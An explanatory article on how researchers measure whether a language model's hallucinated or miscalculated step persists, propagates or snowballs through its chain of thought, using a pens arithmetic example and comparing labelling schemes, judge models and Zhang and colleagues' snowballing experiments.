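# Measuring whether hallucinated errors persist through multi-step reasoning in language models

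## What it means for a hallucinated error to persist

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, all sometimes present a false statement as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a false statement can appear early in the working, with several steps still to go. Studies of error persistence measure whether later steps repeat the false statement, build on it, correct it or make no use of it.

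For example, a supplier has 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 20 pens and shares the rest equally among 4 schools. How many pens does each school get? The correct working is 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76 and 76 ÷ 4 = 19. Suppose a model instead starts with 12 × 8 = 92. Both remaining steps depend on the total number of pens.

### How a model's own words become its input

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in. This loop is autoregressive generation, and it builds the probability of a whole text as a product:

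P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens to its left. Those tokens are the context, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the token sequence that the model receives as input. The context holds the question and whatever the model has written so far. Once the model has written "12 × 8 = 92", those tokens are in the context alongside the 12 boxes of 8, and nothing marks them as wrong. The model can later write that 92 was a mistake, but it can't remove the 92 because the loop only adds text. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) make this point about models that open their reply with "Yes" or "No". The word remains in the context, and a coherent reply then has to justify it. They suspect that training pushes models towards continuations that agree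 with the text already there.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that word-by-word generation is not what causes the first error. Their analysis derives errors from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the model works one word at a time. Word-by-word generation does explain why an error, once made, becomes input to the next step. It doesn't determine what that step will be, because the context still contains the question, which is enough to work out 96 again.

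A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer. The 2022 paper that popularised the term describes "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" leading to the final output (quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, 2026). Writing the steps down helps because later steps can use the earlier results. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, counted the letters it had written, and arrived at 1. Writing the steps down can also hurt, because later steps can use a wrong result as easily as a right one.

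R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some providers keep this text separate from the answer. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes "thinking blocks" that hold Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. In a conversation of several turns, users' software sends these blocks back with each new message, so an error in earlier reasoning can remain in the model's context. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, cautions that the model generates the rationale it displays, which may not be a transcript of its hidden computation. This applies to all such text, so experiments that read chains of thought measure whether an error persists in the written reasoning, not necessarily whether it persists inside the network.

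### Prompt roles and prefilling

Chat models receive their context in labelled parts. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain what the person types, and assistant messages contain the model's own replies. The labels matter here because the same error, such as "12 × 8 = 92", can reach the model as a user's claim or as its own earlier working, and the model may treat the two differently.

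In prefilling, the experimenter writes the opening of the model's reply under the assistant label, and the model continues from there. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response*, a guide for older Claude models, a single opening brace makes the model continue with structured data instead of a preamble. A researcher could also put the pens question in the user message and start the assistant's reply with "There are 12 × 8 = 92 pens." The model then continues from an error presented as its own. The prefix is the part of the chain of thought that already exists when the model takes over. An injected error is one that the experimenter writes into the prefix, and a natural error is one that the model makes unprompted.

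Outsiders can no longer do this with every model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a prefilled final reply, though they still accept assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot switch off that model's thinking, and that the interface checks for changes to the text before a thinking block. Open-weight models, which researchers run on their own machines, have no such restrictions. An experiment on a closed model may have to place the 92 in an earlier turn or in the user's message, which is a somewhat different test.

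### Which errors count as hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), similarly defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Formally, the team divides plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and errors that are believable false statements are hallucinations. In their standard example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. That hallucination is extrinsic because it contradicts the training data or the outside world, whereas miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is intrinsic because it contradicts the prompt. The 92 looks more like the miscount, since the question contains everything needed to refute it.

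Not everybody would call 92 a hallucination. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a scheme in which calculation errors are one of six classes of hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which deliberately corrupts arithmetic solutions, lists "hallucination error" and "calculation error" as separate types. Counting calculation errors as hallucinations is convenient for studying persistence, where what matters is that the model has put a false statement into its own context and presented it as true. But this broad usage covers quite different kinds of error.

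A factual falsehood, such as the wrong birthday, misstates something about the world. An arithmetic slip is a wrong result from the right procedure, as in 12 × 8 = 92. An invalid inference uses the wrong procedure. For example, a model might divide 96 by 4 to get 24 and then subtract 20 pens, leaving each school with 4, when it should have subtracted the pens first. Its calculations are all correct, but they are in the wrong order. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) distinguishes slips from fallacies in the same way. Yu and colleagues add that the repairs differ, because a checker must return to the source to fix an unsupported premise and to the inference to fix a bad step.

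Many persistence experiments nevertheless use arithmetic, because the right answer is known exactly and a wrong one is easy to produce. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) plants faulty carries and altered digits in four-digit multiplications. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model insert one natural-looking mistake into a correct solution. Its sample problem, about the price of apples and oranges, resembles the pens example. It is an assumption that these results also hold for factual hallucinations, because a model can recompute 12 × 8 from the question but can't recover a birthday from a prompt that doesn't contain it.

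Models often have the knowledge needed to repair factual errors too, so that contrast is less sharp than it looks. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) took false facts from models' reasoning, rewrote each as a standalone question and asked the same model. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples, the model had made a mistake during its reasoning about a fact that it answered correctly in isolation.

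The best evidence on whether propagation rates carry over from one task to another comes from Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They altered one step in a correct chain of thought and made the model continue from it. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The word problems had altered numbers or operators, while the other two sets had false claims in words, so Jia and Mu swapped the error types to separate the effect of the error's form from that of the task. False claims in words propagated in only 6.5% of cases on the word problems, and altered numbers propagated in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. Difficulty for the model accounts for most of the gap, and the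 form of the error for very little. A low rate on easy arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about the rate on difficult arithmetic or on facts the model has barely learned.

### Persistence, propagation and snowballing

After "12 × 8 = 92" the model might go on in any of these ways:

| Continuation | Final answer | Fate of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 − 20 = 72, and 72 ÷ 4 = 18 | 18 | Later steps use it |
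| "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96." Then 76, then 19 | 19 | The model says it was wrong and repairs it (explicit correction) |
| "Giving away 20 leaves 76", then 76 ÷ 4 = 19 | 19 | The model drops it without comment (silent bypass) |
| "Giving away 20 leaves 76", then 76 ÷ 2 = 38 | 38 | The model drops it, then misreads the number of schools |

An early error persists if later steps still assert it or rely on it. The first continuation is the obvious case. A less obvious case would be a reply that takes the silent route to 19 but then ends with "so that is how the 92 pens were shared". The 92 persists in that reply even though it did not affect the answer.

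Propagation is narrower, because it requires a later step to use the error as a premise and so inherit its falsity. The subtraction in 92 − 20 = 72 is correct, but 72 is false as a count of the remaining pens, and the same is true of 18. Yu and colleagues require this dependence, so repeating an error, or mentioning it and then discarding it, is not enough to establish propagation. The idea also applies outside arithmetic. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) maps the work of AI research assistants as a graph, with an arrow wherever an earlier hallucination may support a later error. *MedBench v5* (2026) finds that clinical models keep unsupported claims from one turn to the next and reuse them in diagnosis. In the pens problem, it is easy to see that 72 comes from 92, but in longer reasoning, telling an inherited error from a new one takes formal labels.

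Zhang and colleagues use "snowballing" to describe a model that over-commits to an early mistake and so makes further mistakes "that it otherwise would not make". Suppose the model defends its answer of 92 by saying that 10 × 8 = 80 and 2 × 8 = 12. The claim that 2 × 8 = 12 is a new error. It doesn't follow from 92 by any valid step, and a model asked for 2 × 8 on its own would almost certainly say 16. Read literally, the definition also covers 72, since the model would not have written 72 had it started from 96. It is still useful to distinguish snowballing from propagation, because propagation can result from valid reasoning from a false premise, whereas 2 × 8 = 12 is false whatever the premise. The literature uses the term loosely, and *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) applies it to an error that changes form as it passes along a chain of AI agents.

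### What every experiment has to settle

Measuring an error's effect requires comparing the model's answer with what it would have written without the error. The 38 in the last row came from misreading the number of schools, and the same model might well have misread it after a correct 96. Counting that answer as an effect of the 92 would inflate the estimate. Jia and Mu guard against this by altering only chains of thought that had reached the right answer. *PHRBench* (2026) gives models the same science and coding questions with a truthful passage and with passages containing a planted falsehood. Accuracy averages 7.7 percentage points lower with the falsehood.

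Natural errors make it harder to tell what caused later mistakes. A model that wrote 92 unprompted may be poor at multiplication, or the problem may be hard for it, and either could cause later mistakes regardless of the 92. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to a finding that chains of thought containing a wrong fact end in wrong answers more often. Nobody inserted those facts, so difficulty might explain the gap. Injecting the error removes that doubt, but it tests the model on a sentence it might never have written.

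The other decision is how to score the later text. Scoring only the final answer counts both 18 and 38 as failures and both routes to 19 as successes. *PHRBench* labels how a response deals with the false premise (complying with it, avoiding it or correcting it) separately from whether the answer is right, since a model can correct the premise and still make a mistake afterwards. The steps themselves can also be ambiguous. If the model writes "92 − 20 = 76", it may have silently returned to the right value, or it may have made a second mistake that happens to cancel the first.

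Researchers usually leave such judgments to a judge model, a language model that labels another model's output, and the labels can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu tried four differently worded prompts on the same continuations, none of which had followed the error, and the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Some datasets avoid this problem by labelling less. BIG-Bench Mistake, as *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes it, marks only the first logical error in each solution. In the pens problem, this method would label 92 but not 72 or 18. Such labels show where the reasoning first went wrong, but not how many later steps the error affected.

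## Telling a new error from an inherited one

Once a model has written 12 × 8 = 92, a correct subtraction still gives the wrong number of remaining pens. The solution contains one error or three, depending on whether the later results, 72 and 18, count as separate errors. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by checking whether the result of each step is the correct value and, separately, whether it follows from the numbers the model used in that step.

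### Labels from a computation graph

Both checks need a record of which results depend on which. Dziri and colleagues used a computation graph, in which each node is a value and arrows lead to it from its parents, the values used to compute it. In the pens problem, the parents of the total are the 12 and the 8, the parents of the remainder are the total and the 20, and the parents of each school's share are the remainder and the 4.

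Write s(v) for the value that node v should have and ŝ(v) for the value that the model wrote. The value is correct if ŝ(v) = s(v). The computation is correct if the operation f, applied to the parents as the model wrote them, gives the model's result:

f(ŝ(u₁), …, ŝ(uₖ)) = ŝ(v)

The step 92 − 20 = 72 has a correct computation but an incorrect value, because the remainder should be 76. Dziri and colleagues give each node one of four labels:

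| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Value and computation are correct, here and at every earlier node it depends on | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Local error | The parents are correct but the computation is not | 12 × 8 = 92 |
| Propagation error | The computation is correct but at least one parent is not | 92 − 20 = 72 |
| Restoration error | The value is correct but the computation is not | 92 − 20 = 76 |

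"Restoration error" refers to a step that reaches the right number despite an earlier error. The term covers both a silent return to the right value and a second mistake that happens to cancel the first.

The definitions also leave gaps. If the model writes 92 − 20 = 70, the input, the computation and the result are all wrong, and no label fits. No label fits 76 ÷ 4 = 19 either when it follows 92 − 20 = 76. The division and its inputs are correct, but the step isn't fully correct because it still depends on the 92. A persistence study that uses the scheme needs a rule for these cases, because in them the model errs again or recovers.

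Dziri and colleagues applied the labels to GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on written-out solutions. The tasks were long multiplication, logic-grid puzzles, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. Nearly all nodes in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors, in which the model does the right operation on a wrong number, usually outnumbered local errors, in which the operation itself is wrong. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task. When the models multiplied a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in their graphs. The team suspected that the models had memorised many answers without the steps that lead to them.

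These rates come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. The labels don't depend on the model, but Dziri and colleagues note that, without access to a model's internal activations, they could use them to establish only a correlation between a step and the text before it.

The same paper argues that propagation puts a ceiling on long calculations. Suppose that a model applies one operation over and over. From a correct input it errs with probability ε, and from an incorrect input it gets back to the right value with probability at most c. The chance sₙ that the nth value is right then satisfies

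sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). With ε at 2%, the limit is about 5% if c is 0.1% and 90% if c is 18%. Dziri and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that c is far smaller than ε because they were considering a model that reaches the right value by chance. A model that rereads the question and corrects its total has a much larger c. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on an assumed value of c, the recovery rate that persistence experiments try to measure.

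### Rules for ordinary prose

Most chains of thought don't come with a graph showing which steps rely on which, so annotators have to work this out from the wording. Research teams have given them quite different instructions for doing so.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,872 chains of thought in which six models answered questions about audio clips. Two AI models labelled the 23,497 steps, and members of the team checked samples and settled disagreements. The labelling rule distinguishes repeating an error from using it. If an early step falsely reports a dog bark, a later step that only restates the bark counts as correct, but one that uses it to choose an answer counts as wrong. That step takes the error type of the original mistake, a false claim about which sounds are present. Under this rule, 41.3% of the steps were labelled wrong. Because a model that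 restates an error is still asserting it, these labels undercount persistence.

More importantly, the prompt tells the AI annotators to count a false claim as an error only if it appears in the final answer or if a later step on the way to that answer relies on it. If a model writes 92 and then silently continues with 76, the annotator should mark the 92 as correct. This makes sense for a benchmark about errors that affect the outcome. But a researcher who used these labels to estimate how often errors propagate would find that nearly all of them do, because the annotators had already excluded the errors that didn't.

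Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, label whole answers instead of steps. In their benchmark, AI agents work through a series of data-analysis requests, about 33 per task, and later requests build on earlier results. A wrong answer is a cascade error if it meets three conditions:

- it has no obvious new mistake of its own
- it actually uses an earlier result that was wrong
- correcting that earlier result would probably make it right, or close to right.

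The step 92 − 20 = 72 meets all of these. Suppose the model then writes 72 ÷ 2 = 36. It has used the wrong remainder, but the correct one, 76, would have given 38, which is still wrong because the model also misread the number of schools. The main label therefore goes to the new mistake, the misreading, and the inherited error becomes a secondary label. This is one way that errors can hide one another in long tasks.

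The last condition is about what would have happened without the error. Xu and colleagues have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge this from the record instead of correcting the earlier result and rerunning the agent. When people relabelled 200 of the failures without seeing Codex's labels, their main label matched Codex's 81.5% of the time. Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.75. The labels are therefore fairly reproducible, but people and Codex could still agree on a wrong guess, since no rerun was done to check it.

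*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step two labels. The step label records whether that step introduces incorrect or unsupported information. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point is hallucinated, meaning that false premises still influence it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 38.8% of steps were hallucinated, compared with 59.0% of prefixes. The figures were 36.0% and 50.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 13.7% and 27.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting the step rate from the prefix rate gives a minimum for the share of steps that introduced no new error but came while an earlier one still influenced the reasoning, which is 13.9% for the DeepSeek model.

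The prefix label is the closest of these to a direct measure of persistence, but it can't be used to measure how often a lasting error spoils the answer. Lu and colleagues required the last prefix label to agree with whether the final answer was right. They told their annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the answer was right before it labelled the steps, and they discarded any chain of thought whose last label disagreed. This excludes right answers that come with an uncorrected error, although Dziri and colleagues found many of these in multiplication problems. In the remaining data, lasting errors lead to wrong answers 100% of the time by construction.

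To see how much the rules matter, take two solutions to the pens problem. Both start with "12 × 8 = 92" and "So there are 92 pens to start with". One continues with "92 − 20 = 72" and "72 ÷ 4 = 18". The other continues with "Giving away 20 leaves 76" and "76 ÷ 4 = 19". Each has four steps, and the rules give these error counts:

| Rule | Solution ending in 18 | Solution ending in 19 |
|---|---|---|
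| First error only | 1 | 1 |
| Dziri and colleagues | 3 (one local, two propagation) | 2 (one local, one restoration) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 (the restatement is correct) | 0 (nothing relies on the 92) |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 (one new, three cascade) | 2 (one new, one cascade) |
| Lu and colleagues, step label | 1 | 1 |
| Lu and colleagues, prefix label | 4 | 2 |

Some of these counts depend on assumptions. The count for Dziri and colleagues' rule assumes that 92 is the input to the 76, which the model doesn't state. The count for Xu and colleagues' rule treats each step as the answer to a separate request. The count for Lu and colleagues' step label assumes that 72 doesn't "introduce" anything false, since it follows from the 92, but an annotator could reasonably disagree. Whichever assumptions are used, two papers that report different error rates may be describing the same behaviour.

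### Finding the first error

Labelling only the first error, as BIG-Bench Mistake does, avoids much of this problem because the first error can't be inherited. In first-error localisation, a judge model receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if no step is wrong.

ProcessBench is a benchmark for this task in mathematics. It has 3,400 test cases, by Zhao and colleagues' count, and people marked the first errors. A common way to score a judge combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

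F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(sound) / (A(flawed) + A(sound))

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so it penalises a judge that does well on only one kind. A judge that accepts every solution scores 100% on the sound ones and 0% on the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 0. On the school-arithmetic part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reading each solution in a single pass, accepted 98.5% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 45.9% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 62.6.

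*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues applied this definition to 237 solutions that three leading models had written for 79 hard physics questions. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error, and neither does making a plausible claim without a proof, but a false claim made while trying an approach does. They chose the first false step over the step most responsible for the final answer because judging responsibility is harder and less reliable. Under this definition, 92 is an error whether or not the model goes on to use it. Zhao and colleagues gave their AI annotators the opposite instruction.

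Even with a careful definition, experts often disagree about where the first error is. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated the labels for all of them. Where both sides named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance. In a pilot study with six human annotators, pairs agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% if a difference of one step was allowed. The lead author settled the remaining disputes without seeing who had proposed which label. On material this hard, a judge model's accuracy therefore partly measures how often it agrees with one team's judgments.

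Yeadon and colleagues classify a judge's response to each flawed solution as early, exact, late or missed. Late flags are a particular problem for measuring persistence. If a judge accepts the 92 and flags the 72, an inherited error looks like a new one, and the original error seems to have lasted for fewer steps than it did.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the usual way of checking tends to flag a step after the one where the error began. A forward checker takes the steps in order and tests whether each is supported by the problem and the steps already accepted. If a false step looks plausible, the checker accepts it, and the first step it rejects may be one that only inherited the error.

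Suppose the model had written 12 × 8 = 94 in the first step. A careless checker might miss that error, accept 94 − 20 = 74, and flag only the third step, 74 ÷ 4 = 18.5, because no school can receive half a pen.

Wang and colleagues formalize the argument by assigning two values to each step i. Iᵢ = 1 if the problem and the preceding steps support the step, and Oᵢ = 1 if the step is a valid basis for the one that follows. A forward checker stops at the first step with Iᵢ = 0. Their detector also stops at a mismatch, where Iᵢ = 1 but Oᵢ = 0. They prove that this detector never stops later than the forward checker and sometimes stops earlier. They also prove that no rule based on the I values alone can always find the right stopping point, because two solutions can have identical I values and different O values.

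Both results follow almost immediately from the definitions, since an extra reason to stop can't delay the stop. They show that forward checking can miss something, but not how often it does, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how often an error starts at one step and first becomes visible at another. A mismatch also doesn't identify the source of the fault, which could be step i, the next step, or an earlier one.

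Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), therefore adds a search for the source. It needs no extra training, because a language model carries out every stage:

1. The model checks each step against what comes before it and against the step that follows.
2. Where the two checks disagree, the model splits that stretch of reasoning into smaller steps and checks again. The earliest problem that remains is the provisional location.
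3. The model draws up a shortlist of up to five steps where the error might have started, including the provisional location. It rewrites each one and repeats the checks on the new version.
4. The model picks a source from the shortlist, giving weight to steps whose repair removed the inconsistency.

The rewriting is a limited experiment on the solution. The model repairs a candidate step and checks whether it now fits its context. It doesn't write a new continuation from the repaired step, so the experiment doesn't test whether the later errors would have disappeared.

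Wang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), a forward-only method, using the same language models. The first two rows give ranges over four models, with F1 calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The other rows are for Llama-3.3-70B only, on puzzles that involve adding up a triangle of numbers.

| Test | Source of the errors | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, school arithmetic | Natural | 79.1 to 86.8 | 79.1 to 87.4 |
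| Medical reasoning | Injected | 21.8 to 43.0 | 41.3 to 51.2 |
| Number triangle, depth 2 | Injected | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Number triangle, depth 8 | Injected | 46.6 | 56.5 |

PRO gained almost nothing over GoV on natural errors, with F1 differences from −0.2 to +1.1 points depending on the model. It gained 2.3 to 19.5 points on medical reasoning, where the experimenters had planted the errors, but it also raised more false alarms on sound solutions with all four models. Its advantage in the triangles grew with depth. Wang and colleagues would predict this, because a longer calculation leaves more room between an error and its first visible sign, but deeper triangles are also harder to check in every other respect.

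There is only weak evidence that the forward-looking check itself is responsible. When Wang and colleagues removed it from PRO, the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ProcessBench fell from 79.1 to 69.3. But GoV, which has no such check, scored 79.3 with the same model, so the check may mainly compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in PRO.

Their worked example isn't entirely convincing either. In a case about a 10-year-old boy who probably has type 1 diabetes, the planted error is an unsupported causal claim at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 look plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urine output. GoV locates the error at step 5, while PRO locates it at step 2. It's hard to see how the furosemide mistake follows from a premature claim about causes, so step 5 may contain a second error rather than a consequence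 of the first.

It still seems right that a checker can miss a plausible error that becomes apparent later. These results don't establish whether that happens often enough in natural reasoning to distort measurements. On short arithmetic problems it apparently doesn't, or PRO isn't good at catching it. Longer chains of thought might be different, and Wang and colleagues leave those to future work.

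### How far to trust a judge model

Judges' scores depend heavily on the material. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best F1 was 87.4 on school arithmetic, from DeepSeek-V3.2 with PRO, but only 51.2 on medical reasoning. On audio questions, Zhao and colleagues' best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, got a PRMScore of 63.5 out of 100 for finding the first error and 74.8 for finding all the errors. Random guessing gets 2.6 and 44.2 on those tasks, so the lower first-error score doesn't mean that the model is worse at finding first errors. Most of the stronger judges did worse on their own chains of thought than on other models', which is a reason not to let a model label its own errors.

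Judges also rely on the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judge models the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Providing the answer raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share flagged fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

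They then kept the solutions fixed and gave seven of the judges false information about the answer. When the judges were told that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. When they were given a wrong answer as the correct one for a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, even though that step contained no error.

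This matters for the step labels described above, because Zhao and colleagues' AI annotators saw the correct answer and Lu and colleagues' annotator knew whether the model had got it right. That information was true, so invented errors are less of a worry than missed ones. Such annotators are most likely to overlook errors that the model recovered from or that happened not to affect the answer. Persistence studies need those cases to estimate how often errors do not persist.

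## False claims that the model can recognise as false

A model that writes 12 × 8 = 92 may be bad at multiplication, or it may have made the error despite being able to work out 96. Step labels can't separate these cases, because they describe only the text. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues took a false claim that a model had made in support of a wrong answer and asked the same model, in a new session without that answer, whether the claim was true. If the model rejected the claim, they counted the claim as a snowballed hallucination. They reasoned that the model had the knowledge to avoid the claim, so the earlier wrong answer must have led to it. Their inference about the model's knowledge is better supported than their inference about the cause of the error.

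### How the separate-session check works

The team wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, in which a wrong answer calls for a supporting claim that is easy to check:

- **Primes:** Is 9791 a prime number? The numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. A model that answers no is likely to offer factors.
- **Senators:** Was there ever a US senator who represented a certain state and attended a certain college? The right answer is always no, and a model that answers yes is likely to name somebody.
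- **Flights:** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. Is there a series of flights from one city to another? The right answer is always no, and a model that answers yes is likely to give a route with an impossible leg.

Zhang and colleagues expected models to struggle with such questions because they tend to answer before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas testing whether a number is prime or finding a route takes more consecutive steps as the problem grows. Theoretical work suggests that no transformer can solve large enough versions of these two problems within a single token. Nobody has shown that a list of 12 flights is large enough, and the theory doesn't cover the senator questions. Still,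 an answer given in the first token is probably more of a guess than the result of working through the problem.

GPT-4 said that 9791 isn't prime and that it factors into 13 × 751 (which is actually 9763). The team had ChatGPT extract the factors, then asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 9791 is divisible by each, as separate questions. GPT-4 answered no to both. In the senator questions, the team asked whether the named person had represented the state and attended the college. In the flight questions, they picked out the impossible leg by hand, then supplied the flight list again and asked about that leg.

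Sometimes the model did not recognise its claim as false. GPT-4 had named Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, as a graduate of Dartmouth College, which he never attended. In the new session it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917. The team doesn't count such cases as snowballing, since the model may have learned the fact incorrectly.

They ran ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and the 2024 version of the paper added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model got wrong, then the share of those wrong answers whose supporting claim it recognised as false.

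| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.0%, 96.6% | 67.8%, 36.9% | 30.6%, 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4%, 94.3% | 74.8%, 92.5% | 87.0%, 74.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 97.4%, 97.3% | 49.6%, 86.7% | 53.0%, 97.0% |

The paper's headline recognition rates, each averaged across the three sets, are 67% for ChatGPT, 87% for GPT-4 and 94% for LLaMA-2-70B-chat. The ChatGPT figure is slightly too high because the paper gives 98 out of 153 as 68.6%, when it is 64.1%. Correcting this lowers the average from 67.4% to 65.8%.

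The rates behind the averages vary widely. ChatGPT recognised nearly all of its impossible flights but only 37% of its false factorisations, perhaps because factorisations are harder to check. The model can reject a flight if it isn't on the list provided, but to reject a factor it has to do a division without writing out any working, because the prompt asks for a bare yes or no.

In the paper's newest results, from a March 2024 rerun, GPT-3.5 got 88.6% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 75.9% wrong. On average, they recognised 90.7% and 93.4% of their wrong answers as wrong. The 90.7% is based on 471 wrong answers about senators, but the error table lists 371, which would make it 97.6%. Reasoning models seldom answer before reasoning unless an experimenter makes them.

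### Reasoning before answering

Zhang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, making the model reason first, by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question and inspecting the replies by hand. They also tried the prompt on harder questions that combine three of the originals, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. The table pools the three sets in each condition, so its percentages differ slightly from the paper's averages.

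| Model and prompt | Wrong answers out of 1,500 | Recognised false claims | As a share of wrong answers | As a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, original | 902 | 619 | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 141 | 123 | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, original | 1,251 | 1,086 | 86.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 58 | 55 | 94.8% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat, original | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% | 63.1% |
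| LLaMA-2-70B-chat, step by step | 1,003 | 937 | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| ChatGPT, combined questions, step by step | 903 | 691 | 76.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4, combined questions, step by step | 853 | 656 | 76.9% | 43.7% |

The last two columns can move in opposite directions. With the step-by-step prompt, the proportion of questions on which GPT-4 snowballed fell from 72.4% to 3.7%, but the proportion of its wrong answers that snowballed rose from 86.8% to 94.8%. The conference poster by Zhang and colleagues calls this second proportion the "snowball rate". It can rise while snowballing becomes much rarer, because its denominator contains only the wrong answers. The last column is more useful for estimating how often users will meet a snowballed claim.

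Averaging across sets makes the rate even harder to interpret. With step-by-step prompting, ChatGPT recognised 123 of 139 false claims about flights and neither of the 2 about primes. The paper averages the two rates, 88.5% and 0%, to get 44.25%, although ChatGPT recognised 87.2% of the 141 claims overall.

The denominator also leaves out replies with right answers. Zhang and colleagues mention that step-by-step replies sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, and any false claims in those replies aren't counted.

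The false claims also look different when the reasoning comes first. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options from city E, to N, B or C, when there were only two. It then chose the flight to C, which doesn't exist and which it rejected in a separate session. The paper treats the false "three" as the error that led to this choice. The next step, which relies on the flight to C, looks more like ordinary error propagation than like evidence invented to support an answer.

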